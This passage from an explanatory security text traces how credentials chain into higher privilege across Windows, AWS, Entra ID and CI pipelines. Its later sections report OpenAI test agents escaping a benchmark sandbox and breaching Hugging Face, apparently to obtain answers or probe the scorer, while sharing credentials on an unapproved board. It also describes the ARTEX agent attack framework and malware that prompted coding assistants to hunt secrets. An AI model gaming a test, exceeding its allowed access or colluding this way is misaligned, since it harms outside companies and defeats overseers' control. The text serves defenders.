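Another approach prevents dangerous logins before they create an arrow. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* separates administrators by what they manage. Tier 0 contains the systems that control identities, including the domain controllers, which check logins. Tier 1 contains application servers, and tier 2 contains users' workstations. Administrators must never expose their credentials on a lower tier, and nobody on a lower tier may manage a higher one. Under these rules, laptop 1 would refuse Frank's login. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* has since replaced the tiers with a scheme that also covers cloud services, but it keeps the rule that lower levels must not control higher ones.

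A single badly placed server can undo the separation. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026) reports a case from Microsoft's incident response team in which an intruder went from a helpdesk workstation to control of the whole domain in under four hours. The intruder used the organisation's privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and opens sessions for them.

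Such servers often sit in tier 1, although tier 0 administrators use them to reach domain controllers. An intruder who has become a tier 1 administrator can take over the server and wait for a tier 0 administrator to connect. The intruder may not have to wait, because the software often has its own account that can reset every domain administrator's password. UgurTGudekli recommends treating any server that handles tier 0 credentials as part of tier 0, whatever its official tier. Among the four policies for derivable access, this is the one that counts such access as already held.

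### Protecting the stored secrets

Windows also has features that make the secrets harder to steal. Microsoft's *Why You Should Use RDP RestrictedAdmin* describes a Remote Desktop mode that never sends reusable credentials to the remote computer, only a service ticket or a response to a one-time challenge. Credential Guard is meant to protect network credentials more broadly, even on a computer that an intruder has compromised.

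These features are worth having, but the protection they give depends on who controls the machine. UgurTGudekli points out that a tier 1 administrator can use ordinary management tools to switch off Credential Guard on any server in that tier. An intruder can also avoid having to steal the secret by inserting code into programs the user is already running. Petri's *Why You Should Use Microsoft’s Active Directory Administrative Tier Model* therefore recommends using tiers in addition to the newer protections.

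### How common such paths are now

Attackers have since used these chains against real companies. SpecterOps (2025) describes how a group called Storm-0501 stole one credential after another until it had domain administrator rights, then crossed into the victim's cloud accounts. SpecterOps argues that entitlement reviews and privileged access tools could not have stopped the group from moving between machines, because they don't manage the secrets that remain after a login. SpecterOps sells an alternative to those tools, but Microsoft's account of the misplaced server supports part of its argument.

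There is little independent evidence about how many companies are still exposed. SpecterOps' *2026 Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026), a survey of more than 500 security and identity leaders, found that 35% had fully implemented a system for managing attack paths and 39% checked for them continuously. The survey measures the use of products like those SpecterOps sells, not how many attack paths remain.

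The most relevant figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as relayed by Fruge (2026) in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in*, written for XM Cyber, a vendor that sells path mapping. Fruge reports that in 16% of the organisations Verizon analysed, an attacker with low-level privileges had about an 80% chance of reaching a key administrative account. He also reports that 83% of privilege escalation incidents involved no software vulnerability, so patches would not have prevented them.

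Fruge doesn't say how many organisations Verizon examined or how it calculated the chance. The figures can't be compared with Heat-ray's 981 in 1,000, which is the share of starting machines inside one organisation. He describes a graph of users, groups, permissions and trust relationships, but doesn't mention logins. If Verizon left logins out, the true exposure is probably higher.

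## Cloud roles: from one developer's token to administrator

Intruders who collect logins in an office network can often move from there into the company's cloud accounts, as Storm-0501 did. A cloud account holds the computers, storage and databases a company rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs do most of the work there, and they need credentials to call one another.

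AWS supplies many of these credentials through roles. A role is a set of permissions that a principal can take on temporarily. Its trust rule lists who may take it on, and its policies list what they may then do. When a listed principal asks for the role, AWS returns a token that has the role's permissions and usually expires within hours.

A trust rule can also admit principals from outside AWS. Many companies keep their code on GitHub, where an automated pipeline tests each change and installs it in the cloud. Such a pipeline used to need a permanent AWS key stored on GitHub. With federated trust, GitHub instead signs a short statement identifying the running pipeline, and AWS checks the signature and returns a temporary token. There is no permanent AWS key to steal, but anyone who can run that pipeline can get the token.

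### Three days from a stolen token to administrator

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intrusion, by a group it calls UNC6426, in which this kind of trust led to the loss of a whole cloud environment. In August 2025, someone put malicious code into nx, a popular free package for building software. A developer at the victim company opened a code editor with an nx plugin, which updated itself and ran the code. The malware copied the developer's GitHub token and posted it in a public GitHub repository.

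An unknown group used the token that same day. UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub environment two days later and reached AWS the day after that.

| What the intruders held | What it allowed | Rule that led to the next credential |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's GitHub token | Access to the company's GitHub environment | Whoever can add a pipeline can read the secrets that GitHub gives to it |
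| A GitHub service account's credentials | Running pipelines as that account | AWS gives a token for the deployment role to pipelines that GitHub vouches for |
| A temporary token for the deployment role | Creating cloud resources, including new roles | Whoever can create a role and choose its policies can make an administrator |
| A new administrator role | Everything in the AWS environment | None needed |

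The whole chain took less than 72 hours. UNC6426 then copied files from storage, shut down production machines and databases, decrypted application keys, and made all of the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed three days after the first theft and quickly removed the intruders, but they had already done this damage.

The deployment role was the decisive mistake because it could create roles and attach the standard administrator policy to them. A reviewer could easily have accepted that a deployment pipeline needs to create roles, since new software often needs a role of its own. But with both permissions, the deployment role's closure included every permission in the environment before any intruder arrived, even though the role did not have the administrator policy itself.

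The token's short life made little difference, because UNC6426 needed it only long enough to create a role that would outlast it. An intruder can also keep coming back for new tokens. In another case in Google's report, a group called UNC4899 tricked a developer into running malware and probably used the credentials on his workstation to enter the company's cloud environment. It changed the deployment settings so that service account tokens appeared in the logs, and used one to reach a more sensitive system. It installed a back door there before the token expired, so it no longer needed the token. It later found a permanent database password in a program's settings, changed the login details of several customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

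### Where the first token came from

The nx package was itself compromised through a chain of this kind. *S1ngularity*, the nx team's own account, written by Strumpflohner, dates the attack to 26 August 2025, two days later than Google does. Three weaknesses made it possible. First, an automated check handled the titles of proposed code changes unsafely, so an outsider could make it run commands. Second, the check ran with a token that could change the repository, because the project still had an old GitHub default. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. Third, a program as well as a person could start the publishing pipeline.

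The attackers used the check's token to add a branch containing an altered script, then started the publishing pipeline on that branch. The pipeline had the token for publishing nx, and the script sent that token to the attackers. The infected versions were available for four hours. Nx has about six million installs a week.

In *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 2,349 different stolen secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories that the malware had created. About half still worked when GitGuardian checked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. These contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid, about ten times as many working credentials as in the original theft.

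The malware also prompted AI coding tools on the victims' machines to search for useful files. GitGuardian found that this produced the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried it, and reports that some tools refused because the request looked like credential theft.

Nx has since replaced its stored publishing token with federated trust between GitHub and the package registry. UNC6426 exploited the same kind of arrangement, so on its own this would have shifted the risk from a stolen token to a compromised pipeline. The new setup is an improvement because Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor, so an intruder who controls the repository still needs that person's approval.

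### Handing a role to a service

UNC6426 created a new administrator role, but an intruder can often use one that already exists. Whoever starts a virtual machine in AWS can assign it a role, for example to let it read a database, and programs on the machine then receive tokens for that role. AWS calls this passing a role and requires a separate permission for it, because otherwise anyone who could start a machine could use the strongest role in the account.

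Suppose Dana, a developer, is allowed to start machines and pass any role to them. She starts a machine, gives it a role and tells it what to run. Her program can then do anything the role allows, even if Dana cannot do it from her own account.

For a service s, such as the one that runs virtual machines, let T(s) be the set of roles whose trust rules admit that service. Let R be the set of roles Dana may pass. If she can start a job in s and control what it runs, her closure includes the permissions of every role in

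R ∩ T(s).

Suppose the account has three roles. Reports can read sales figures, Backup can copy and delete databases, and Admin can do everything. The virtual machine service can use Reports and Backup. Only a service that runs short programs called functions can use Admin.

| Dana's permissions | Roles she can use |
|---|---|
| Start machines | None |
| Pass any role | None |
| Start machines and pass any role | Reports and Backup |
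| Start machines and pass only Reports | Reports |
| Start machines, create and run functions, and pass any role | All three |

Dana's access also depends on settings other than her own permissions. If a colleague changes Admin's trust rule to let virtual machines use that role, Dana can become an administrator.

The fix is to list the roles Dana may pass. Datadog's cloud configuration rule *IAM role policy passRole allows all* recommends this instead of a wildcard that covers every role. It works as long as the listed roles have limited permissions. If Reports could create new roles with any policies, Dana could use it to gain administrator access in one more step.

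The same exchange works with other services that run work under a role. Datadog's *Role with privilege escalation by actions 'cloudformation:CreateStack' and 'iam:PassRole'* describes it for AWS's deployment service, which UNC6426 also used. A principal asks the service to build something and gives it a stronger role to use.

### A catalogue of paths

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of such paths in AWS, with 65 entries at its launch that December. Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs had listed 21 in 2018, and a practice environment released in 2021 eventually included 31. The catalogue sorts paths into five types.

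| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing one's own permissions | A user rewrites a policy that applies to her |
| Taking over another principal | A user creates a new access key for a colleague's account |
| Passing a role to a new job | Dana starts a machine with the Backup role |
| Changing an existing job | A user replaces the code of a function that already has a role |
| Reading stored credentials | A user lists functions and finds passwords in their settings |

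The launch edition had no entries of the last type because its author was unsure whether they belonged there. A reviewer should still look for them, as UNC4899's database password shows. This is difficult because permission to read settings can lead to nothing in one account and to a production database in another, depending on what somebody has stored there.

Even the other types need more than the right permissions. Someone who may change the code of functions gains nothing if the account has no functions or none of them has a role. If the functions have only weak roles, she gains only weak permissions. Her new code also has to run, so if she can't run the function herself, she has to wait until something else does. The catalogue therefore lists the conditions for each path and identifies those that lead to administrator access.

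These conditions help a reviewer decide what to fix first. But they can change, so a path that gives no stronger access today still belongs in the closure.

One of the 65 paths goes through AgentCore, a part of Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI agents. AgentCore can run code for an agent in a hosted environment, which can have a role. A user who is allowed to create the environment, pass it a role, start a session and run code in it can gain the role's permissions. Datadog Security Labs groups this path with those for virtual machines and functions because the steps are the same. The path does not involve the AI model, so making the agent more reliable would not close it.

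By May 2026 the project had added *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments that defenders can set up, attack and remove. Security teams can use them to test whether their alarms go off when somebody follows a path.

### Refresh tokens that work for a whole family of apps

In AWS, a principal exchanges its own identity for a role. Microsoft's cloud login service lets the holder of a token issued to one app exchange it for access intended for a different app.

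When Alice signs in to an app, the login service, now called Entra ID, gives the app two tokens. The access token opens a particular service, such as her email, and lasts about an hour. The refresh token can last 90 days, and the app uses it to get new access tokens without asking her to sign in again. OAuth 2.0, the standard that governs these exchanges, restricts a refresh token to the app that received it and only lets it produce access tokens with the same permissions or fewer.

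In *Family Matters*, Cobb, Larcher-Gore and Syynimaa (2022) found that some of Microsoft's own apps don't follow this rule. They set up a test organisation, obtained tokens for about 600 Microsoft apps across 40 services, and tried to exchange each refresh token. They found 13 apps that could use one another's refresh tokens, and later added three more. The 16 included Teams, OneDrive, the Edge browser, Bing search and a command-line program for managing Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls such a group a family of client IDs, and there was only one.

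If scope(c) is the access that the login service gives to app c, an ordinary refresh token for app a yields at most scope(a). A family refresh token yields

scope(c_1) ∪ scope(c_2) ∪ … ∪ scope(c_16),

whichever of the 16 apps Alice signed in to. For example, Teams can read and change her calendar. Someone who steals the refresh token of her Bing search app can exchange it for a Teams token and then change her calendar too, although she only signed in to search.

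Cobb and colleagues reported this to Microsoft in November 2021. Microsoft replied that it had built the feature on purpose, to match how phone apps from one publisher share logins. It did not consider the exchange privilege escalation, because a family token gives no more access than the user already has.

Microsoft's answer is correct if the principal is Alice, because the stolen token can't open a file that she can't open. But OAuth exists so that an app can have less access than its user, and the search app gains access that nobody consented to give it. Least privilege applies to programs as well as people, so Cobb and colleagues have the better argument. They also point out that the exchange works on all platforms, although Microsoft's reason for it concerns phones.

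A second factor doesn't stop the exchange, just as it doesn't stop the use of stolen Kerberos tickets. A policy that blocks one app fails if another app in the family has the same access. In 2022, the sign-in log didn't record which app had originally received the refresh token, so defenders couldn't use the log to spot an exchange between apps.

The feature still exists. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security company ERNW, reproduced the exchange and found that Microsoft's documentation still barely mentions it. RFC 9700, the current security guidance for OAuth, requires refresh tokens to be bound to the permissions and services the user agreed to, to prevent privilege escalation. A newer Microsoft feature, which lets apps embedded in a host such as Teams get their tokens through the host, also allows one app's refresh token to work for another.

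Microsoft now offers Token Protection, which binds refresh tokens to a device. ERNW found that this stops a thief on another computer from using tokens already issued to supported desktop apps. Token Protection covers only Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, mainly on Windows, and an attacker can bypass part of it under the recommended settings. It also ties the token to a machine rather than to an app, so it doesn't restore the limit that Alice's consent was supposed to set.

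Cancelling stolen tokens early has similar gaps. Of 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could test, 33 supported a system that cancels access tokens after events such as the deletion of an account. The program that requests an access token chooses whether the token can be cancelled this way, so a thief with a refresh token can request one that can't.

### Permission boundaries

A company that lets its pipeline create roles can still limit what those roles do. AWS provides permissions boundaries for this. A boundary is a policy that sets the most a user or role can do, without granting anything. If P is the set of permissions that a role's own policies grant and B is its boundary, the role can use at most

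P ∩ B.

A role with the full administrator policy and a boundary that covers only storage can therefore use storage and nothing else.

To protect a pipeline, the company lets its deployment role create roles only if each new role carries a particular boundary. Under this rule, UNC6426 could still have created a role and attached the administrator policy, but the role would have had only the permissions inside the boundary. The deployment role must not be able to remove or edit the boundary, since either would reopen the path. It must also be unable to attach new policies to older roles that have no boundary.

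A boundary on Dana's account doesn't limit what a role she passes can do. If she may pass Backup, which has no boundary, her machine can still delete databases because it acts as Backup, not as Dana. A pipeline's boundary also has to allow its real work. A pipeline that replaces old production machines needs permission to shut them down, and an intruder can use the same permission to cause an outage.

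Google recommends removing permanent permission to create roles or attach policies, and requiring a second approval or a short time window when somebody needs it. It also suggests that a pipeline which only maintains existing systems should be allowed to update deployments but not create them. This second measure is weak without the first, because an update can add new resources, including roles, to an existing deployment.

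### Conditions on trust

The company can also narrow the trust rule that lets GitHub's pipelines into AWS. GitHub's signed statement identifies the repository and usually the branch, and the AWS rule can require particular values for them. If the rule accepts every repository in the company, an attacker can reach the deployment role through the least protected one.

UNC6426 was already inside the company's GitHub environment, so a rule that checked only the company's name would not have stopped it. A rule that accepted only a protected branch, where a second person has to approve every change, would have been harder to satisfy. But even that rule would have failed if the stolen service account could approve changes or turn off the protection. Google does not report what conditions the victim had set.

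Google advises Google Cloud users to give the pipeline's outside identity few permissions beyond the right to act as a second account, which has only the permissions deployment requires. This helps because the second account is kept narrow and its permissions can be checked in one place. The extra step itself does not reduce the pipeline's closure, since anyone who controls the pipeline can still use everything the second account has.

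### Programs that search for paths

A large company may have thousands of roles, so people use software to compute what each one can reach. The software first has to collect each user's permissions from several places. In AWS, they can come from policies written into the user's account, shared policies attached to it, and the user's groups (*SkyEye*, 2025). The software then applies its derivation rules and looks for a route to an administrator. One commercial check, Datadog's *AWS IAM role without administrative access has a direct privilege-escalation path*, reports roles that don't look like administrators but have a direct route to becoming one. Once a company knows the routes, it can choose which to cut, much as Heat-ray did for office logins.

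The result depends on the list of rules, and the lists are incomplete. Datadog Security Labs found that every open-source tool it evaluated missed the same 27 of its 65 paths (42%). Some tools were no longer maintained, and some of the missing paths were small variations on known ones. In one documented path, a user passes a role to AWS's deployment service and creates a deployment. Nobody had documented a nearly identical path that uses the same service's feature for creating several deployments at once.

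A test in April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), compared five scanners:

| Scanner | Paths found out of 57 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 93% |
| Prowler | 37 | 65% |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 35% |
| PMapper | 19 | 33% |
| CloudFox | 4 | 7% |

The test includes a warning that this ranking favours cloud-audit, because 25 of the 57 paths come from cloud-audit's own catalogue. Cloud-audit found all 25, and Prowler found six. Of the other 32, Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit found 28. Finding all 57 took three scanners. The scores also count only paths already documented, and AWS keeps adding services that create new ones, so a clean report from any of these scanners is weak evidence that an account is safe. Any path they find is still usually worth closing.

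A scanner that reads only AWS settings would also have missed half of UNC6426's route. It could have reported that the deployment role could create an administrator, which would have been enough to prevent the worst of the damage. But it would have needed GitHub's settings, including who could add a pipeline and which secrets the pipelines received, to discover that a developer's GitHub token led to that role.

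## AI agents that gathered credentials by themselves

An AI agent can search for a path to stronger access without the list of rules that a scanner needs. It can try a credential on live systems and then use whatever that credential opens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They moved from one machine to several internal clusters, which are groups of computers managed as one system.

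OpenAI had not asked the agents to gather credentials. It was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when they left their test environment and reached other companies' systems.

### From a dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face set out the stages on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

| What the agents held | What it opened |
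|---|---|
| A way to submit a dataset | Running their own code in a program that processes datasets |
| Control of that program | Control of the machine it ran on |
| Control of the machine | Credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and clusters |
| Those credentials | Several internal clusters |

Hugging Face invites ordinary users to submit datasets. Because of flaws in how it processed those datasets, such a user could eventually gain access to several internal clusters. A review of staff accounts would not have found this path, because it started with a right that nobody thinks of as privileged.

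The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, public datasets or published software. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not show which credential opened which cluster, so it is hard to judge how far separate credentials would have contained the intrusion. Suppose a company has three clusters that all accept the same credential. An intruder who steals it can enter all three, and can control them if the credential carries full administrative rights. With a separate credential for each cluster, the intruder could enter only one at first and would have to find the next credential there.

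### 17,600 actions, most of which failed

Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline on 27 July. In the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counts about 17,600 actions that it could recover, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. That is an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

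| Day in July | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Setting up outside the test environment |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Moving through clusters and networks |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code systems |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing lasting access, cleaning up |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday, 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that they were inside for about two and a half days.

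Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions "failed" and "went nowhere". The ones that worked were enough to form a path. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. In his view, the agent was mapping out what it could do.

An agent can list the permissions of a credential it has just found by sending many dry-run requests, without documentation and without breaking anything. A cloud service typically checks the caller's permissions before it simulates an action, so each reply shows whether the credential would allow the real action. The list covers only that credential. To learn what the next one allows, the agent has to obtain it and start again.

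Early reports of the attack described a single agent. The website breached.company has since corrected its coverage and cites a later investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board. Agents can use a channel like that to pool any credentials they find, so anyone assessing such a group would have to compute one closure for all of its members, even if the test was supposed to keep them apart.

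### How the two companies connected their halves

For several days, neither company could trace the attack's full path. Hugging Face knew which of its credentials the intruders had used, but not who they were. OpenAI could examine its agents' activity, but did not know that they had caused the breach Hugging Face had announced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it.

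Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### What the agents were after

The logs record what the agents did, but Hugging Face could only infer their aims. In the passage on Schneier's site, it writes that "as far as we were able to infer", the agent worked out that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's reference solutions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing those solutions.

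OpenAI gave a more general explanation, that the models were trying to solve the evaluation problem. Unlike Hugging Face, METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at taking the answers. All three organizations trace the intrusion to the test, and none says the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face.

The dry runs are weak evidence on this point. Carreira took them as a sign of caution, and they did spare Hugging Face some damage. But they also efficiently reveal what a credential allows, so an intruder with worse intentions might use them too. The cleanup on the last day is just as ambiguous, since an intruder might delete files to hide its activity or just because the job is finished.

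The stolen credentials would have given the same access whatever the agents' aims. Aims matter more for predicting who will look for a way to gain that access. Few people assessing Hugging Face's defences would have listed a model being tested at another company among the likely intruders.

### ARTEX: people set the goal and agents find the route

In the intrusions that Microsoft and Amazon disclosed in November 2026, people chose the targets. The intruders used ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer called Autumn-27 put it on GitHub in July. By November, Microsoft had seen six groups use it, including some linked to China and North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

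An operator gives ARTEX a goal in plain language. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* and Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describe what happens next.

1. One agent breaks the goal into smaller targets whose completion it can check.
2. A planning agent reads a graph of the machines, services and weaknesses found so far, and hands out short tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and add what they discover to the graph.
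4. Each addition sets the planning agent to work again, until the goal is reached.

This resembles the pass-by-pass procedure for computing a closure, but the attacker's task is easier. A reviewer needs to know every rule in advance, while ARTEX discovers rules by trying things and can stop at the first route that works.

### Five minutes from a leaked secret to a vault

In Microsoft's best-known example, an AI agent found a client secret, a password that a program uses to prove its identity, in public code on GitHub. The agent signed in to Entra ID as that program and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store passwords, keys and certificates. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the agent was taking data from the vault five minutes after the search on GitHub began.

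The path needed only two rules:

- Whoever has the client secret can act as the program.
- Whoever can act as the program can read what it may read in the vault.

A secret taken from the vault may give access to a database or another account, so a reviewer who recorded the program's permission as "read access to the vault" would have understated what the program could access.

A batch of requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface, and corrected requests succeeded about 28 seconds later. Help Net Security's article presents this as an agent fixing its own mistake without human help. According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), Microsoft was more careful and treated such sequences as consistent with adaptive problem-solving. A well-written script can also try a second version when the first one fails.

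Infobae notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Reports differ on the tool. Help Net Security's article attributes the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft linked it to agentic software in general.

### One application's credentials, thousands of customers

In an earlier ARTEX campaign in October, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 obtained credentials for several cloud applications made by ConnectWise. ConnectWise's customers had given those applications access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. The intruders used these shared credentials to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. With four application credentials, they made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes.

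The same group also made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. With the application credentials, the group didn't need to guess a password or have a user sign in. Huntress, a security company, counted more than 300 organisations where a sign-in from the attackers' address succeeded. In one of them, an application added itself to the top administrator role and created new secrets valid until 2028.

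A customer who approved a ConnectWise backup application gave one supplier access for one purpose. The same credentials gave the supplier access to hundreds of customers, and no single customer could see that total. The application could also promote itself to administrator, which gave it far more access than backups require.

It is less clear how much the AI agents contributed. Huntress saw the sign-ins occur a few seconds apart and follow a sorted list of organisations, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Ordinary programs could already do that part of the work years ago.

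### Stolen keys that paid for the search

Moses explains on Amazon's security blog that the company runs decoy servers, some of which imitate services that provide AI models. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent these servers requests containing the agents' working memory from real campaigns, which gave Amazon an unusually direct view of ARTEX.

In the largest campaign, agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet and took the keys those applications used to pay for AI models. They checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool, which paid for the model that ran the next searches (Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*). The pooled keys gave the intruders more computing time at the victims' expense but, unlike Alice's and Bob's grants, did not combine into a stronger right.

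The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed sequence, prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and grade every credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Grading a credential by its reach requires a rough estimate of its closure, which many of the credentials' owners don't have. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of the hundreds of targets named in the records.

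### GitGuardian's test with nine planted credentials

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, has tested how readily such agents find credentials. It planted nine in a simulated GitHub repository and had a version of ARTEX with no dedicated tool for finding secrets search for them. Some were in configuration files, some on side branches and some in old versions of the code. One was an AWS key that the imaginary developer had deleted in the change after the one that added it.

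The agent found eight of the nine credentials, including the deleted key, in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions asked it only to assess the repository's security. It then declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only discovery.

GitGuardian concludes that the agent chose by itself to look for secrets. But security assessments normally include looking for exposed passwords, so this is weak evidence of what an agent with an unrelated job would do. GitGuardian's account, in Help Net Security, includes no comparison with a person or a conventional scanner, and the company profits if readers worry about leaked secrets. The result still makes it plausible that an agent can do this kind of search with everyday programming tools alone. Only four of the roughly 45 attack frameworks that GitGuardian catalogued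 included a secret scanner.

Defenders can run the same search. GitHub checks the whole history of public repositories for secrets, including side branches, for free. Revoking the secrets that turn up is harder. More than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

### What became cheaper

Few of the weaknesses in these cases were new. Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and it says the same about AI-assisted attacks in general in its annual security report. But it found that the work that follows a break-in, such as finding credentials and moving between machines, now takes minutes instead of days (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*).

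A simple calculation shows why this matters for access that people have decided to tolerate. Suppose an intruder has to check N places, each check costs c, and the search is likely to yield something worth V. The search pays only if

V > N · c.

Suppose one of 1,000 old repositories contains a key worth $500 to a thief. A person who checks them at $2 each would spend $2,000, more than the key is worth. An agent that checks them at one cent each would spend $10. The key and its permissions are the same in both cases, but in the first case the owner could reasonably have expected nobody to look. In the campaign that Amazon observed, the victims were paying for the model, so the cost per check was even lower for the intruders.

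At five minutes per action, a person would have needed about 37 forty-hour weeks to carry out the 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face. This overstates the labour the agent saved, because a skilled intruder would have skipped many of the dead ends. But an agent that can make thousands of failed attempts doesn't need the experience a person uses to decide which ones to skip.

Long paths are also less of an obstacle than they were. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports a test in which AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found and followed a 32-step path to take over an entire simulated company network. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show that the models could do this while being watched.

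### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

Many security specialists think that the AI element distracts from familiar failings. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code at Hugging Face, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends the usual remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring machine accounts. Microsoft's report blames "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

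The ARTEX cases support this view. The owner could have broken the five-minute path by cancelling the client secret, by not letting that program read the vault, or by using a managed identity, which gives developers no client secret to leave in their code. In the Barracuda case that Black Engineer describes, intruders started from an unused cloud key and took over about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours. Deleting an unused key takes almost no effort. Some evidence also suggests that basic defences deter AI-assisted intruders. One such intruder, who broke into more than 600 firewalls, moved on to easier systems when he met well-protected ones, Moses said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*.

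The agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in its software that no credential policy would have removed. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the developer Simon Willison called the attack very sophisticated. Narrower credentials on the first machine could still have limited what the agents did next.

The specialists seem right about what to fix, but no large organisation fixes everything. Most decide what to leave by asking how likely anyone is to find it, and they have assumed that searching is slow and takes skill. An old key in a forgotten repository, or a test account with too many rights, may now deserve attention before problems that used to look more urgent.

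Leaving a known path to stronger access open and monitoring it has also become harder to justify. If an agent starts emptying a vault within five minutes, an alert that someone reads after an hour comes too late. GitGuardian recommends revoking exposed credentials automatically, but a company that does this without knowing which programs use a credential may shut down its own services. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

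AI agents also make searching easier for defenders. Hugging Face used them to search more than 17,000 recorded events and map which credentials the intruders had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI services had refused the job because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines.

The intruders' agents have so far been easy to notice. By default, ARTEX does not try to hide its bursts of requests and rapid retries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that future ones may not. An agent that already has a valid credential also has less need for conspicuous activity, because its sign-in looks much like that of the program it is impersonating.

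## When an agent's permitted actions combine into a forbidden result

OpenAI's agents and the ARTEX agents used credentials that their owners had never meant them to have, but an agent doing ordinary office work can cause a leak using only its own permissions. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of these four steps, but the company allows salary data only for internal use, and the email sends some of it outside the company.

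Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering. They cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that found 365 flaws involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with a tool that queries a database and another that manages projects on GitHub. Its policy lets an agent use either tool but stops it from putting database records into a GitHub update.

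A reviewer could find the salary problem in advance by computing the agent's closure, since an agent that can read a file and send email can email the file. But removing either permission would stop the agent from doing its job, because the company wants it to read salaries and send email without emailing the salaries. The restriction therefore has to apply to the data as well as to the agent.

### Permissions that travel with the data

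ChainCaps is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. For each piece of data, ChainCaps keeps a set of places it may still go, such as a folder or a web address. Jiang and colleagues call this set a budget.

When a tool t makes a new value y from the inputs x_1 to x_k, the new value's budget is

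B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x_1) ∩ … ∩ B(x_k),

where Pass(t) is a limit that applies to everything the tool produces. The new value can go only where all of its inputs could go.

Suppose the company recognises four destinations, which are the user's screen, the HR folder, the email list and outside websites. The budgets in the salary example might be:

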